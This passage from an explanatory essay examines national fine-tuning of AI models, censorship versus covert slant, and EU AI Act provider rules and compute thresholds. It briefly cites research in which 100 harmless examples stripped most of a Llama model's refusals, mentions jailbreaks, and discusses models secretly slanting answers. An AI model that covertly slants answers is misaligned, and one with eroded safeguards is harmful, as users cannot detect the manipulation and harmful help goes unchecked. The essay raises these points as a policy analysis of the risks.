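Leaving the starting model unchanged isn't neutral either, because its original developers decided which subjects need caution, mostly with other countries in mind. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* describes AI models as cultural products as much as technical tools.

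Local law can also demand more protection than the original developer provided. The European Union has banned AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's legal update *EU AI Act News* (2026). Few people would call this local content rule censorship. It covers systems that companies put on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against such use, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

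Albergotti uses the word "censor" for companies that restrict content at a government's request, but he mainly argues that the restrictions won't work well. Models are somewhat unpredictable, and people can jailbreak them. Users can also switch to open models, some small enough to run on a phone, and dissidents could distribute versions fine-tuned to question their rulers. He therefore expects governments to find AI models harder to control than social media.

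That may be true for determined users, but censorship that is easy to evade can still change what most people read. Most people use whatever is convenient, and an official at work may have no choice.

Persuasion raises a different problem because users may never suspect that an answer is slanted, whereas after a refusal they know that something is missing and can look elsewhere. Answers are also private, so journalists can't compare them with what everyone else received, as they can with a newspaper. OpenAI acknowledges this danger in its commitments against manipulation and against undermining human autonomy. A version used only by officials could still affect the public through the letters and policy papers it helps them write.

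Disclosed restrictions based on a published law are therefore much easier to defend than an undisclosed slant. They can still be unjust, as a law against discussing gay rights would be, but citizens can at least see and contest them.

### Who counts as the provider of a modified model?

The European Union has fairly detailed rules on who is responsible for a model after someone modifies it. Its AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A public authority can be a provider. The rules apply in Estonia but wouldn't cover a chatbot used only in Abu Dhabi.

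The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. The Commission's page dates the guidelines 18 July 2025, but Mayer Brown gives two different dates in 2026. The Commission may have revised them, but the computing threshold that the firm describes for a general-purpose model matches the 2025 text.

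The European Commission (2025) treats everything a provider does to its model after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI fine-tunes ChatGPT for Estonian schools, the result is legally still OpenAI's model. If another organisation modifies a model, whether the result still legally counts as the original provider's depends on how big the change is and who controls the weights.

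| Arrangement | Who controls the weights | Likely provider under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer adapts its own model | Original developer | Original developer |
| A customer fine-tunes through the developer's service | Original developer | Depends on the case, but control of the weights points to the developer |
| A ministry makes a small change to downloaded weights | Ministry | Original developer, for the original model only |
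| A ministry makes a significant change to downloaded weights | Ministry | Ministry, for its modification |
| A ministry trains a model from scratch | Ministry | Ministry |

The first row can be more complicated when a company sells another developer's model under its own name. If a company commissions a model and puts it on the EU market itself, that company is the provider. So if OpenAI built a chatbot for G42 and G42 sold it in Europe as its own, G42 might be responsible.

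### Why most regional fine-tuning stays below one third

A change is significant if it greatly alters what a model can do, how general it is, or the "systemic risk" it poses, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

For ordinary fine-tuning, this comes down to a comparison of token counts. Since training on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, further training on $D'$ tokens crosses the threshold when

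$$6ND' > \tfrac{1}{3} \times 6ND, \quad \text{or} \quad D' > \tfrac{D}{3}$$

The number of parameters cancels out, so a developer who adapts a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold. The ten-billion-token adaptation used earlier as an example is one five-hundredth of that, and the instruction fine-tuning on 2 million tokens is less than a millionth. Even Apertus 1.5 8B, with 4 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, stayed below the threshold. The test wouldn't have applied to it anyway, because the Swiss team was modifying its own model.

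Many companies don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't find out the figure or estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

- For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. If a frontier model used 450 billion parameters per token, as Vladimir Nesov guessed for one line of Claude models, a modifier would reach this after about 1.2 trillion tokens.
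- For any other model, it is a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. With 70 billion parameters, that takes only about 79 billion tokens.

The second threshold is low enough that continuing the pretraining of a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of Arabic would exceed it, but the same work would use far less than a third of the compute used to train a model like Apertus. It is therefore better to start from a model whose developer publishes its size and token count.

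The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the one-third threshold, and that this is intentional because the Commission doesn't want to burden everyone who builds on an existing model. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on the guidelines, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

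### Computation is a poor measure of lost safeguards

The one-third test is a reasonable way to predict new abilities, which usually take a lot of training, but a poor way to predict the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues removed most of a Llama model's refusals by training it on 100 harmless examples, which took a minute fraction of the original compute. A ministry that did the same by accident wouldn't normally become the provider of the damaged model.

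The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. But the evidence on fine-tuning with harmless data suggests that the effect of small modifications on refusals is hard to foresee too. Meta, for example, could hardly have predicted what a thousand Hindi examples would do to one of its chatbots. The guidelines leave some room to cover smaller modifications, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes changes in systemic risk. But the FAQ describes the threshold more firmly, so a modifier who stays below it can probably expect the Commission not to intervene.

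Crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily oblige anyone to test refusals either. A provider's ordinary duties are to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For a modifier, these duties cover only the modification. The Act requires safety evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports only for models with systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Training Apertus 70B took about two-thirds of that, and Jais 2 less than a tenth. For most open regional models, the EU's rules on general-purpose models don't require anyone to check that the refusals still work.

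Other parts of the Act apply to the finished product, however little computation the fine-tuning took. Since 2 August 2026, providers of new chatbots have had to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. Stricter duties for "high-risk" uses, including some in education, employment and border control, start on 2 December 2027, as Mayer Brown explains. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. A ministry that advertises a national assistant for every purpose could therefore take on more duties than it expects.

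### What the licence leaves to the ministry

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets a government download, modify and redistribute the model. Users must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, and anyone who distributes a model built from Llama 3.1 must begin that model's name with "Llama". A company that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out needs separate permission. Meta supplies the weights without a warranty, and users take on the risks of using or redistributing them. If a ministry's fine-tuning makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, the licence doesn't require Meta to fix the problem.

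The limit on large companies hardly matters to a ministry, but it affects the model's status in Europe. The European Commission lists restrictions based on the number of users among the terms that prevent a licence from counting as "free and open-source". Providers of models that do qualify, and that pose no systemic risk, don't have to document them for the authorities or for the companies that build on them. Models under Meta's terms don't qualify, so Meta has to provide that documentation, although it has until 2 August 2027 for models released before August 2025. This might help a ministry, since the documentation has to cover the training data and the model's intended tasks.

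Safety conditions don't automatically disqualify a licence. A developer may verify users' identities if it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin, and may place proportionate limits on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. The Apertus team records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy, which could be compatible with these rules, depending on the terms. Such a licence can forbid a ministry from using the model to cause harm, but the ministry still has to find out whether its own fine-tuning has made the model more likely to help with harmful requests.
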